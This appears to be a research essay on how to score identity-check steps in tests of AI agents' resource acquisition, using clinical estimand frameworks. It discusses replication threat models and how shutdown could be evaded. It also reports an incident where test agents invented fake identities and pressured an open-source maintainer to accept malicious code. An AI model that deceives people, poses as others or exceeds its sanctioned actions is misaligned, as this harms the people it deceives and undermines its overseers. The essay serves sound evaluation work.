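# How to score steps that need a real human identity in tests of AI agents' ability to acquire resources

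## Where identity checks stop an agent in a resource acquisition test

A resource acquisition evaluation tests whether an AI agent can obtain money, computing power or online accounts through its own actions. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, usually as part of a larger study of whether an AI system could keep running without human support. The tasks tend to involve a bank, a payment company or a cloud provider, which at some point asks the customer for identification. An AI agent has no real human identity of its own to provide. Evaluators can score this step in several ways, and their choice changes what a result means.

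### Why evaluators test for money and computing power

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, a research group that tests AI models, grouped earning money and buying computing power with installing the model's own weights and software on new machines, and with noticing when a plan has failed and changing it. They called these abilities together "autonomous replication and adaptation".

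Kinniment and colleagues worried about how to put an upper limit on risk. An evaluator who tests one copy of a model for a few hours learns something about what that copy might do. But if the model can earn and spend money, the evaluator has to consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which could pay for faster computing, further training or people's help. They deliberately left out whether a model could steal its own weights from its developer, because they wanted an assessment that would still hold if somebody else leaked the weights.

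Money also matters because most agents stop when somebody stops paying for them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes levels of agent independence. At the lowest level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop the agent by killing the process or revoking the credentials. An agent reaches the next level when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating costs (E[R] ≥ C, where C is the total cost of model calls, outside tools, cloud rental, transaction fees and failed attempts). It can then keep running after the sponsor stops paying.

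A self-funded agent at this level is still fairly easy to stop because it depends on one host or one identity-gated account. Whoever shuts that down can disable the agent, whatever its balance. Qu and colleagues argue that shutdown becomes a serious problem once the agent can start new copies faster than others take them down. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not build or measure such an agent. Still, it is a reason to give accounts separate attention, since an agent may need an account in a real person's name, and that account also gives other people a way to stop it.

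### What counts as a run, and as a success

In these tests, an agent is a language model connected to a scaffolding program. The program sends the model a goal and a list of available actions, carries out the action the model picks (such as a typed command or a click in a browser), adds the outcome to the text the model sees next, and repeats. Kinniment and colleagues defined a task as four sets of instructions. One is for the agent, and the other three tell people how to prepare the environment, when to step in and simulate an action's result, and how to grade the outcome. A run is one agent's single attempt at a task, and it ends when the agent returns an answer or clearly will not reach one.

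The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs self-replication tests that include identity checks and buying cloud computing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* normally uses ten runs of each task per model. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the grading criterion, so on any one task it moves in steps of ten percentage points.

Suppose that to pass a test, an agent must rent a server that answers requests. The server needs a billing account, and the provider won't open one until it knows which person or company will pay. This is an identity-gated step, meaning the agent cannot finish by the intended route without passing an identity check. The agent may have compared prices, chosen the right machine and filled in every other field correctly, but a grader who can only mark the run "complete" or "not complete" cannot record that progress.

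Many sign-ups fail for reasons other than an identity check. Kinniment and colleagues encountered two different causes, a bot-detection puzzle that halted a browsing session and a model's refusal to try.

### What an identity check asks for

An identity check is a step where a service requires proof that the customer is a particular real person or registered company. The US standards institute NIST wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for federal agencies and firms that provide such checks. The guidelines divide checks on people into three parts. Resolution means collecting enough details and evidence to pick out one real individual. Validation means confirming the evidence is genuine and the details are accurate. Verification means confirming the applicant is the rightful holder of that evidence.

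Services use different combinations of identity checks. They may ask for a passport or driving licence, compare its photograph with a live picture of the applicant's face, look up the applicant's details in a database, or have a trained member of staff review the case. NIST allows both a fully automated process and a video session with a trained member of staff. Its highest level of assurance requires an attended session on site and at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint.

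Banks make these checks because know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require them and similar firms to establish who their customers are. In the United States, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), requires a bank, with a few exceptions, to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. The bank must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, using documents, other methods or both. For a company, the documents might be certified articles of incorporation or a business licence. Other methods include contacting the customer and comparing the details with a credit bureau's records or a public database.

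The legal standard is a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows the customer's true identity, and each bank fits its procedures to its own risks, so there is no single official check for an evaluator to copy. A bank can also finish verification after the account opens, and it must have procedures for closing the account if verification fails. An evaluator who scores "account opened" as a success may therefore be counting an account that a real bank would close a week later.

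Other countries have their own KYC rules. Cloud providers and online marketplaces often check customers' identities to limit fraud and unpaid bills. A provider that accepts only payment cards relies partly on checks the card issuer has already made, so an agent can run into a bank's identity check without visiting a bank's website.

Some sellers of computing accept cryptocurrency, where whoever holds the cryptographic key controls the funds and no bank has to vouch for the owner. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to depend on these sellers because ordinary banking is so hard for such agents to enter. Failing an identity check therefore shows only that one route is blocked, and the agent may or may not have another.

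### Opening an account, proving an identity, showing authority

People use the phrase "creating an account" for three steps that ask very different things of an agent.

Signing up with an email address or a phone number usually requires control of that address or number and little else. Most email sign-ups seem to fit NIST's category for services that do no identity proofing, where nobody has to link the applicant to a specific real-life person. A better agent will generally be better at these sign-ups. But many countries require phone companies to register each SIM card to a named person, so getting a phone number can require an identity check.

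Proving a legal identity depends on who the applicant is, so filling in forms well helps only applicants who already have a legal identity.

Showing authority means showing that one is allowed to use a payment method or act for a company. An employee can pay with a company card because the company allows it, but the two remain separate parties. The bank rule in the eCFR likewise distinguishes a corporate customer from the people who control its account. The bank first tries to verify the company, and checks the signatories only if documents and database comparisons fail to verify it.

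An agent can have legitimate authority to act for someone else. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes software that buys data or carries out transactions under a mandate, while the legal principal, the party for whom the software acts, remains a person or an institution. If a firm gives an agent a card with a spending limit, the agent's purchases within that limit are legitimate, but the identity behind the card is still the firm's.

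### Why skill cannot produce a truthful pass

Greater ability doesn't give an agent a legal identity, though it helps with most other obstacles in a test. A stronger model writes better code and gets lost on fewer websites.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, defines a bank's customer as a person who opens a new account. Under the general definitions in the eCFR, "person" covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, associations and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not currently recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, so an AI agent is none of these. NIST's own definition of "person" is narrower, covering only natural persons and explicitly excluding "non-person entities".

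The American definition of a customer covers accounts opened for those who cannot open one in their own right, such as a child or a group that is not a legal person, like a civic club. In these cases, the customer is the individual who opens the account. If a bank were willing to treat an AI agent like a civic club, a human would still have to open the account, and the identity that passed the check would be the human's. Gong makes a related point about traditional finance, where a software agent cannot act as a counterparty on its own and somebody has to take it through account opening, KYC screening and an agreement about who is liable.

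An agent working alone cannot honestly pass an identity check. It can stop and report that it needs a person, which is arguably the right behaviour, but a crude grading scheme will mark this as a failure. If it passes without the real participation of a person or company, it does so through a false claim about who the customer is. A very capable agent might be good at making such claims, and under some threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause a given harm, and with whose help), an evaluator would want to measure that skill.

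An evaluator cannot lawfully measure whether an agent can pass identity checks by testing it on a bank that doesn't know about the test. Using forged documents or another person's details to open an account breaks fraud or identity-crime laws in most countries, and the agent's lack of legal standing does not protect the evaluator. Qu and colleagues note that liability for what software does typically falls on its developers, deployers or operators, and they cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot's developers. An evaluator who tells an agent to deceive a bank seems to be in a weaker legal position than those developers, because the deception is the purpose of the test.

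Such a test would also do harm outside the laboratory. A bank that cannot verify a customer's identity must consider filing a Suspicious Activity Report, which alerts the authorities to possible crime. Under the rule in the eCFR, it must also keep the customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. The evaluator would put false entries in those records and might trigger an investigation. If the details belonged to a real person, that person could spend months clearing up the consequences. Such caution is ordinary in agent testing. For example, Kinniment and colleagues had human overseers vet actions that would affect the real world and, in rare cases, simulate the result.

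A bank could in principle agree to let evaluators test an agent against its identity checks, much as companies hire outsiders to test their computer security. The bank's consent would remove much of the legal difficulty. But the results would apply only to that bank's procedures, under the terms it set, and the evaluator would still have to decide how to score identity checks at every other service in the test.

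### Four ways to score the step

Evaluators can score the run as a hard failure, meaning it fails because the agent did not pass the identity check. They can replace the real service with a mock verifier, a simulated identity-checking service that they run themselves, and score what the agent does there. They can use granted credentials, meaning they give the agent an account, payment method or test identity that lets it skip the check. Or they can report a conditional score, the agent's success rate on some of the other steps, given that it is already past the check.

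## What each scoring rule actually estimates

The same agent can score 0, 0.63 or 0.7 on the same task, depending on which of the four options the evaluator picks. Splitting the server-rental task at the identity check shows where the gaps come from. Before the check, the agent compares providers, chooses a machine and fills in the order. Afterwards, it pays, starts the machine and gets it to answer requests.

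### One formula for the whole task

Four probabilities describe how a run can go:

- a is the chance that the agent completes the steps before the check.
- g is the chance that it passes the check unaided, once it gets there.
- r is the chance that an agent refused at the check finds a route that asks for no identity, such as a seller that accepts cryptocurrency.
- b is the chance that it completes the later steps, once it is past the check or around it.

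An agent at the check can get further in two ways. It can pass, with probability g. Or it can fail to pass, with probability 1 − g, and then find another route with probability r. Multiplying by the chances for the earlier and later steps gives the end-to-end success rate, the share of complete runs that reach the final goal from the beginning:

end-to-end success = a × [g + (1 − g) × r] × b

Suppose a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 (invented figures). If the check never stopped the agent, it would succeed in 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of runs, which is the ceiling. An honest agent working alone has no identity to present, so g = 0, the bracketed term reduces to r, and the success rate is 0.63 × r. That is 0 if every seller checks identities, 0.126 if r = 0.2 and 0.315 if r = 0.5. Measuring a and b more precisely doesn't help an evaluator who has no idea what r is.

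The formula assumes that the later steps are equally hard on both routes, which may be false. A seller that skips identity checks might also have worse documentation or less reliable machines. If b fell to 0.5 on that route, an honest agent with r = 0.5 would succeed in 22.5% of runs instead of 31.5%.

### What happens to each term

Hard failure sets r to zero because the run fails at the check, whatever the agent might have done next. That leaves a × g × b, which is zero for an honest agent even if a improves from 0.1 to 0.9.

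A mock verifier replaces g with a different probability, m, the chance that the agent passes the mock. If the test offers no other route, the score estimates a × m × b. The value of m depends at least as much on the evaluator's design as on the agent's ability. A mock that accepts every completed form gives a score of 0.63, and one that rejects half gives 0.315. An honest agent with r = 0.5 would also succeed in 0.315 of real runs, but the match is a coincidence.

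Granting credentials gets the agent past the check every time, which sets g to 1. The score then estimates a × b, or 0.63, as long as the agent still has to do the earlier steps. If the evaluator provides the account at the start and the earlier steps existed only to open it, the agent skips them and the score estimates only b, or 0.7.

A conditional score covers one part of the task. For the later steps, it estimates *b*, which the evaluator can measure by starting the agent from a milestone, an intermediate state just past the check. The evaluator can also report *a* separately for the earlier steps.

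| Scoring option | Quantity estimated | What happens to g and r | Score if a = 0.9, b = 0.7, g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard failure | a × g × b | g stays, r becomes 0 | 0 |
| Mock verifier, no other route | a × m × b | m replaces g, r drops out | 0.63 × m |
| Granted credentials at the check | a × b | g becomes 1, r no longer matters | 0.63 |
| Conditional score, later steps | b | both drop out | 0.7 |

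None of the four options measures r. To measure it, an evaluator has to let the agent continue after it is refused, with real or simulated alternatives available.

More runs won't close these gaps, because they only reduce sampling error. With ten runs per task, a success rate of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.15, which is too large to distinguish it from 0.7. A thousand runs would separate the two easily, but the hard-failure score would still be zero.

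The choice of scoring rule can also change which of two agents looks more capable. Suppose a second agent has a = 0.7 and b = 0.8. With granted credentials, the example agent scores higher, 0.63 to 0.56. On the conditional score for the later steps, the second agent scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7. Under hard failure, both score zero. If the second agent is also better at finding other sellers (say r = 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the example agent), it succeeds in 28% of real runs and the example agent in 6.3%.

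### Naming the target

An estimand is the exact quantity a score is meant to estimate, including how it treats obstacles along the way. The estimator is the method of calculation, and the estimate is the resulting number. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applied this idea to published rankings of AI agents and found that the same runs can support several scores that estimate different quantities. On one benchmark, tau2-bench, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts worked raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over single-attempt scoring, with no change in the agents themselves.

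Even a plain average can estimate two different quantities. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement of its work on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one figure without saying which they mean.

Medical statisticians have worked on a closer relative of the identity-check problem. Patients in a drug trial stop taking the drug, take a rescue medicine or die before the final measurement. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known by its code E9(R1), is guidance from an international council that harmonises drug regulators' technical requirements. It uses the term "intercurrent events" for things that happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean, or whether they exist at all. ICH lists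 five strategies for them:

- Treatment policy: use the patient's final outcome whether or not the event happened.
- Composite variable: make the event part of the outcome, for example by counting it as a failure.
- Hypothetical: ask what the outcome would have been in a stated scenario without the event.
- While on treatment: use only what happened before the event.
- Principal stratum: restrict the question to patients who would never have the event, or to those who would.

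*The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an imaginary participant who scores 3 after a month and then stops treatment before the final measurement at month two. A composite strategy can give this person a 0, while the while-on-treatment strategy gives 3. The hypothetical strategy gives 9, the score the person would have reached by continuing treatment. Nobody observes that score, so a statistician has to estimate it.

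### Matching the four options to the strategies

In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) adapt ICH's framework to AI. They ask evaluators to specify the population of interest, how they acquire and handle data, the metric, and how they combine results. None of these four components is a rule for handling events that interrupt a task halfway. No published work appears to match the four identity-check options to ICH's strategies, so the matching below is an interpretation, and some options fit more than one strategy.

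Hard failure is a composite strategy. ICH's example is a patient who stops treatment because of toxicity. If the trial already classifies patients as successes or failures, stopping counts as "another mode of failure". ICH considers this strategy fairly safe statistically and worries more about interpretation, because the assigned failure should reflect a real lack of benefit to the patient. The same concern applies to agent tests. If the agent could have rented a server elsewhere, a score of zero reflects the evaluator's rule rather than how the attempt would have ended.

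Mock verifiers and granted credentials are both hypothetical strategies, in which the evaluator asks what the agent would have done if the check had not stopped it. Kahan and colleagues argue that such a question has no definite answer until somebody specifies how the event would have been avoided. In their example, asthma patients stop taking a drug because it causes mild headaches. The results if they had continued could depend on whether they took a painkiller or a lower dose. An agent might get past an identity check through a willing person, a registered company or a provider that doesn't ask for identification. The route affects later steps, since a person who lends an account can also close it. With granted credentials the route is fairly obvious, because somebody has lent the agent an account, but with a mock verifier the evaluator has to state it.

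When credentials are granted, an evaluator could also more simply define the thing under test as an agent plus a human sponsor's account. The 0.63 is then an ordinary success rate for that combination, which makes sense to estimate if the threat model includes a sponsor. ICH similarly lets a trial define its treatment as a drug added to an existing therapy, so that a change in that therapy's dose no longer counts as an interruption.

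The conditional score is the hardest to classify. Scoring the earlier steps alone resembles the while-on-treatment strategy, since it uses only what happened before the interruption. For the later steps, the classification depends on how the evaluator obtains the score. Starting every run just past the check is another hypothetical strategy. Selecting the runs that happened to pass looks like the principal stratum strategy, but ICH warns against confusing patients who would have an event under a given treatment with those who actually had it.

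*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between the effect of a treatment plan among patients who followed it and the effect if every patient had. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter for an agent. Suppose the agent keeps careful notes in half its runs. A mock verifier passes 80% of the careful runs and 20% of the careless ones, and after the check the agent finishes 90% of careful runs and 50% of careless ones. If the evaluator starts every run past the check, 70% finish. Among the runs the mock passes, 82% finish, because four in five of those are careful. Both figures are correct for what they measure, but only the 82% belongs in the product a × m × b for this mock.

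The remaining strategy, treatment policy, matches none of the four options. An evaluator following it would let the agent continue after being refused, and would then record whether a server was running at the end. This estimates the full formula, including r.

### Where the analogy breaks

No honest agent passes the identity check unaided, so the "success rate among runs that passed" is zero divided by zero. The evaluator can obtain a conditional score only by placing the agent past the check. Most drug trials don't have this problem because some patients tolerate the treatment, so the principal stratum of those patients isn't empty.

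An evaluator can restore a saved environment, place the agent past the identity check and observe what it does. This makes b a measurement rather than an inference, but only for the staged situation. Evaluators must still assume that a real account would behave like the staged one. Clinical trials don't have this option, because a patient who stopped taking a drug in March cannot go back and continue it. *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* therefore likens the hypothetical strategy to imputation, the statistical filling-in of missing data, and Kahan and colleagues note that the trial's own data cannot confirm the assumptions behind it.

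A clinical estimand also compares outcomes under two treatments, so some errors that affect both groups partly cancel. Evaluators usually compare an agent's success rate with a fixed threshold, so they have no second group to offset such errors.

Counting an interruption as a failure is a strict rule when a company wants to prove its drug works, but not in a test of dangerous abilities, where it lowers the agent's score and makes the model look safer. ICH recognises a similar problem in trials that aim to show a new drug is no worse than an old one. Patients who stop or switch treatments can make the two drugs look more alike than they are, which helps the company's case.

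Hernán and colleagues have a more basic complaint about ICH's list, which they think mixes up estimands with estimators. "While on treatment", for instance, specifies which data to use but not what those data should estimate. They would rather start by describing the trial that would answer the question, including what patients should do when something goes wrong. If the plan calls for stopping a drug when serious side effects appear, a patient who stops for that reason has followed the plan, but one who stops because they dislike the doctor has not.

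This advice also applies well to identity checks. Suppose an agent stops at the check and asks for a human. If it was told to use only accounts it could open truthfully, it has followed its instructions, but it has given up early if it was told to get a server by any lawful route. The evaluator has to decide which instruction applies before the first run, since both cases end without a server.

### Task validity and outcome validity

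A scoring rule can have a clear estimand and still measure it badly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the test targets. Outcome validity means that a positive score reflects real success at the task. The paper assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

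An identity check that the agent can't pass breaks task validity. When a task is meant to test whether an agent can find, buy and run a server, an agent with a = 1 and b = 1 has all those skills but still scores zero. Something similar happened by accident in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section had broken because websites had changed, which led to a 28-point underestimate of one leading agent's performance.

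Zhu and colleagues recommend building an automatic solver to prove that a task is possible. No such program could honestly pass a real identity check unless the evaluator lent it an identity. But whether the task is valid depends on the ability it is meant to measure. If the evaluator wants to know whether an agent can get a server from this one provider with no human help, a score of zero may be correct, because the identity check is part of what the agent must get past.

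A scoring rule that rewards agents for recognising an impassable identity check and stopping can also reward agents that do nothing. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench has this problem. It includes requests that agents should refuse, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket, and its grader counts such a task as passed if the database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%. An evaluator who rewards stopping at the identity check would have to confirm that the agent reached it and understood why it could go no further.

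A lenient mock breaks outcome validity. If the mock accepts any name and any image file, the grader records "account opened" for applications that every real provider would reject. With m = 0.8, the example agent scores about 0.5 on a route where an honest agent's real chance is zero. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, had a similar fault. Its grader credited one type of attack whenever a certain command appeared in the database log, whether or not the database had executed it. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5%.

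A lenient mock does less damage if the evaluator grades only the final server and describes the result as success when identity is no obstacle. The result is misleading if the evaluator presents the mock's approvals as evidence that the agent can pass real identity checks.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by using one part of the test to decide whether the agent gets through and another to award the score. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of agents doing machine-learning research, does this, following Zhu and colleagues' checklist. A separate evaluation agent computes every score with standard code that the tested agent did not write, and an auditing agent reads each run for attempts to game the grading. In an identity-check test, a second grader could read the application and record whether its claims were true.

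Reading the logs also helps explain scores of zero. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses hundreds of agent logs to catalogue ways that outcome-only scoring can overstate or understate ability. An agent that crashes while comparing prices and an agent refused at the identity check both end without a server, and only the log shows which happened. ICH asks trial reports to state how many intercurrent events occurred in each group and when. The equivalent for an agent test is to report how many runs reached the check, how many got past it, and what the agent did after a refusal. Of 100 runs of the example agent, about 90 would reach the check, and only those can provide information about g or r.

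## Counting the identity check as a failure

Hard failure is the simplest of the four scoring rules. An honest agent working alone cannot pass the identity check in the server-rental task, so the run ends there and the evaluator records a zero, the same score given to an agent that never gets past the provider's home page.

Hard failure is also easy to implement, because nobody has to build a mock service or lend out an account. An evaluator can even adopt it by accident, by writing a grader that checks only for a working server and not thinking about identity.

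### What ten zeros can show

A string of zeros can be good evidence. Suppose an agent attempts a step that it could in principle pass, and fails ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The evaluator can then say, with 95% confidence, that the agent's success rate on the step is below about 26%. This is a weak claim. Lowering the bound to below 5% takes 59 straight failures, and lowering it to below 1% takes 299.

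*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work for AI agents, reports a zero score that is informative in this way. Four models attempted one of its tasks 32 times in total and failed every time because they missed the same mandatory requirement, a check on how much capacity remained for payments to suppliers. In one failure that the paper traces, the agent read the amount already drawn on a loan but left it out of its calculation. A more careful agent would have done the calculation correctly, so the failures are evidence about skill. The upper bound on the success rate is about 9% if all four models were equally likely to succeed. It is 31% for any one model, assuming each made eight attempts.

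Ten zeros at an impassable identity check are different because the evaluator knew before the first run that an honest agent could not pass. The ten refusals therefore add no information about the check. They also add none about the later steps, because the agent never got to pay for a machine, start it or make it answer requests. With no attempts at those steps, the upper bound on the agent's success rate there is 100%.

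If the identity check never stopped the example agent from the formula (a = 0.9, b = 0.7), it would succeed in 63% of runs and fail all ten runs in about one of every 20,000 sets of ten. Under hard failure, it fails all ten every time. A reader who took those zeros for ordinary failures would wrongly conclude that the agent can't run a server.

Partial scores help, up to a point. Bank-World reports results for each criterion as well as for the whole task, so a reader can see what an agent finished before or despite a fatal error. The research group Epoch AI describes a similar practice on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks. The OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard gives both the share of tasks completed in full and the average share of checkpoints passed. For the server task, a partial score would at least show whether the agent reached the identity check. But every later checkpoint would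 be blank, and an evaluator who counted those blanks as failures would repeat the mistake of counting the identity check as one. Checkpoints the agent never tried therefore need to be recorded separately from those it failed.

### The case for leaving the check in

There is still a good argument for hard failure. If the threat model is an agent running without human help, the agent will have to deal with real banks and cloud providers, many of which will check its identity. An evaluator who removes that check tests the agent under easier conditions than it would face in the real world. If every seller checks identities, the example agent's chance of renting a server honestly is zero, and a reported 0.63 is a large overstatement.

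Setting up a company for the agent doesn't remove the barrier. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an agent placed inside a shell company or a trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. This seems right, although the paper isn't neutral about how much the barrier matters, since it goes on to propose a blockchain-based economy in which agents would need banks less.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in commerce carried out by AI agents, describes it as unsettled who the "customer" is when an agent controls an account and transacts independently. The customer could be whoever deployed the agent or the company that supplied the model. *SoK* suggests that the deployer complete the identity check and bind their own legal identity to the agent, which would remain an automated process with no regulatory status of its own. This would add a human sponsor to the threat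 model, which counting the check as a failure avoids.

With hard failure, the evaluator also doesn't have to choose how strict the check should be, as they would with a mock verifier. Two laboratories that test the same agent on the same provider should therefore both get zero.

### Every route needs a check

All of this supports scoring the check as a hard failure only if every route in the threat model includes an identity check that the agent cannot pass. If even one route has no such check, a score of zero is wrong.

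A method in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tool use, shows what it would take to establish the condition. To turn solvable agent tasks into impossible ones, the researchers had several models attempt each task, kept the successful runs and removed any tool that all of those runs had used. For example, if every successful run of a payment task used the payment tool, removing it should make the task impossible.

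For the server task, the same test is whether every successful way of getting a server includes an identity check. Cheng and colleagues had a big advantage in answering their version, because each task came with a fixed list of tools. Even so, human reviewers who examined 283 of the altered tasks found 15 that an agent could still complete with the remaining tools. Cheng and colleagues warn that removing a tool no longer guarantees that a task is impossible when agents can find new ones. Agents can do that on the internet, so an evaluator who has met an identity check at three cloud providers has not shown that every way of getting a server includes one.

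Some routes to acquiring resources may not require a human identity. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources, because people swap it so easily for goods and services. That is too strong, because the agent must first earn the currency and then find a seller that accepts it and doesn't ask for identification. But even if the claim is only partly right, it is a problem for a rule that depends on every route being closed.

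*on the loose*, an essay on agents with no human owner, describes how they might pay their own computing bills, in some cases by selling services to people. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses a hosting service advertised as running AI agents without centralised gatekeepers. According to the essay, the service is probably a scam, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year. This evidence is thin because it consists of arguments, a forecast and a probable scam, and neither essay measures how often a refused agent finds another seller. It does, however, shift the burden of proof onto anyone who wants to treat the lack of legal standing as decisive.

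Laws could also close routes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that AI agents be registered to a responsible legal person, and that an agent seeking computing power, payment or data have to present a credential at each "governed boundary". If governments adopted such a scheme and every seller complied, scoring the identity check as a hard failure would be close to the correct rule. According to the paper, however, the scheme's benefit grows with the proportion of agents registered, and that proportion falls for as long as people deploy agents without registering them.

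The chance r that a refused agent finds a route with no identity check can change even if the model doesn't, because a new seller can raise it or a new law can lower it. Evaluators who give a zero for a hard failure should therefore include the date and a list of the routes they considered.

The error can be large. With g = 0, raising r from 0 to 0.5 lifts the example agent's real success rate from 0 to 0.315, while its hard-failure score stays at 0. Even r = 0.1 gives a real success rate of 0.063. If fifty copies of the agent tried independently, at least one would succeed about 96% of the time. That figure depends heavily on independence, and copies of one model tend to try the same things, while a seller that turns one away will probably turn away the rest. Still, an evaluator whose threat model includes thousands of copies cannot treat 6% as zero.

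If the agent were allowed to continue after a refusal, ten scores of zero would again be informative, but they would provide only weak evidence. The 26% bound would then apply to the product a × r × b. Even an evaluator who knew that a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 could conclude only that r is below about 0.41. With the same a and b, if r were 0.2, ten runs would produce no successes about a quarter of the time.

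### Giving credit for stopping

Some benchmark designers include impossible tasks and reward agents for recognising them. In *OSWorld*, the original version of that benchmark, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents a FAIL action for declaring a task impossible. Of the 369 tasks, 30 were impossible, typically because a real user had asked for a feature that the software no longer had or never had. An agent that chose FAIL on one of these got full marks. In the setting they analysed most closely, OpenAI's GPT-4V succeeded on five of the 30 impossible tasks (16.67%) and on 13.34% of the possible ones.

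Those five may overstate its ability. Xie and colleagues noticed that agents in some settings gave up easily, and so got credit on impossible tasks without really working out that they were impossible. As on τ-bench, the grading could reward an agent for doing nothing. An agent that chose FAIL immediately on every task would have scored 8.1% overall, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input in the main results. Agents have since scored far higher, and the top entry in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) stood at 90.2% in August. But a grader that checks only the final action still can't distinguish a lazy refusal on an impossible task from a well-founded one.

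*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) handles this better. It gives agents honest ways to respond to an unachievable task, such as messaging the user or reporting that the goal is infeasible. A grader then reads the agent's reasoning and action and awards 0, 1 or 2 points. For an identity check, such a grader could distinguish an agent that wrote "this step needs a real customer, please ask one" from an agent that quit because a page loaded slowly.

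Stopping when a task is impossible also seems to be a separate ability from completing tasks. Cheng and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. The models wrongly carried on with between 23.5% and 73.9% of the impossible tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the largest share of the solvable tasks, 59.6%, but carried on with 54.6% of the impossible ones. Having one model plan and another execute the plan cut this kind of error to 2.6% in the best pairing, so a score for stopping measures the scaffolding as well as the model.

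Copying this kind of label into a resource acquisition evaluation would be a mistake. In Cheng and colleagues' tasks, carrying on is always an error, provided the tasks really are impossible. But after an identity check turns an agent away, the evaluator may most want to measure the agent's ability to carry on. If the evaluator has labelled the task infeasible when another seller exists, an agent that quits gets full marks and one that finds a lawful alternative gets none.

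The other reason is that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities means a worrying agent, whereas on OSWorld it means a useful one. Full marks for stopping would therefore make an agent that behaved well look more capable of acquiring resources. Credit for stopping belongs in a separate score that measures conduct.

Evaluators of ordinary computer use handle troublesome accounts more simply, by leaving out the tasks that need them. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld counted 361 tasks because most evaluations exclude eight that involve Google Drive, citing technical difficulties with Google accounts. That is reasonable in a test of office work, but in a test of whether an agent can get accounts, it would remove part of what is being measured.

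### Invented identities in a live test

Hard failure does have a safety advantage because the run stops at the check. To measure r, an evaluator has to let the agent keep looking, and on the live internet its search may involve people who never agreed to take part.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) learned that agents in one of its tests had taken unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The test did not involve identity checks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tackled a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment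 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, though it thought that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

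The agent used these invented identities for ordinary online sign-ups, not to pass a legal identity check. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the agent opened an account on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and then a second account posing as another user. Neither sign-up required it to convince a bank that it was a particular real person. The incident therefore provides no estimate of g and does not show that AI agents can get through KYC.

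It does bear on the assumption that the agent is honest, because the agents invented people without being told to deceive, while pursuing a goal someone else had set. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent will stop at the identity check and ask for help. The evaluator should observe whether the agent tries to make a false claim there, and report that separately from whether the claim would work.

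The causes of the incident also matter for test design. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. UK AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but it does not regard this as a full explanation, because an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. An identity check that no unaided agent can honestly pass is also an impossible step, so an evaluator who combines it with open internet access and pressure to finish recreates one of the conditions behind the incident. No one knows how often an agent would misbehave in a server-rental test, since a hacking challenge involves attacking systems and renting a server does not.

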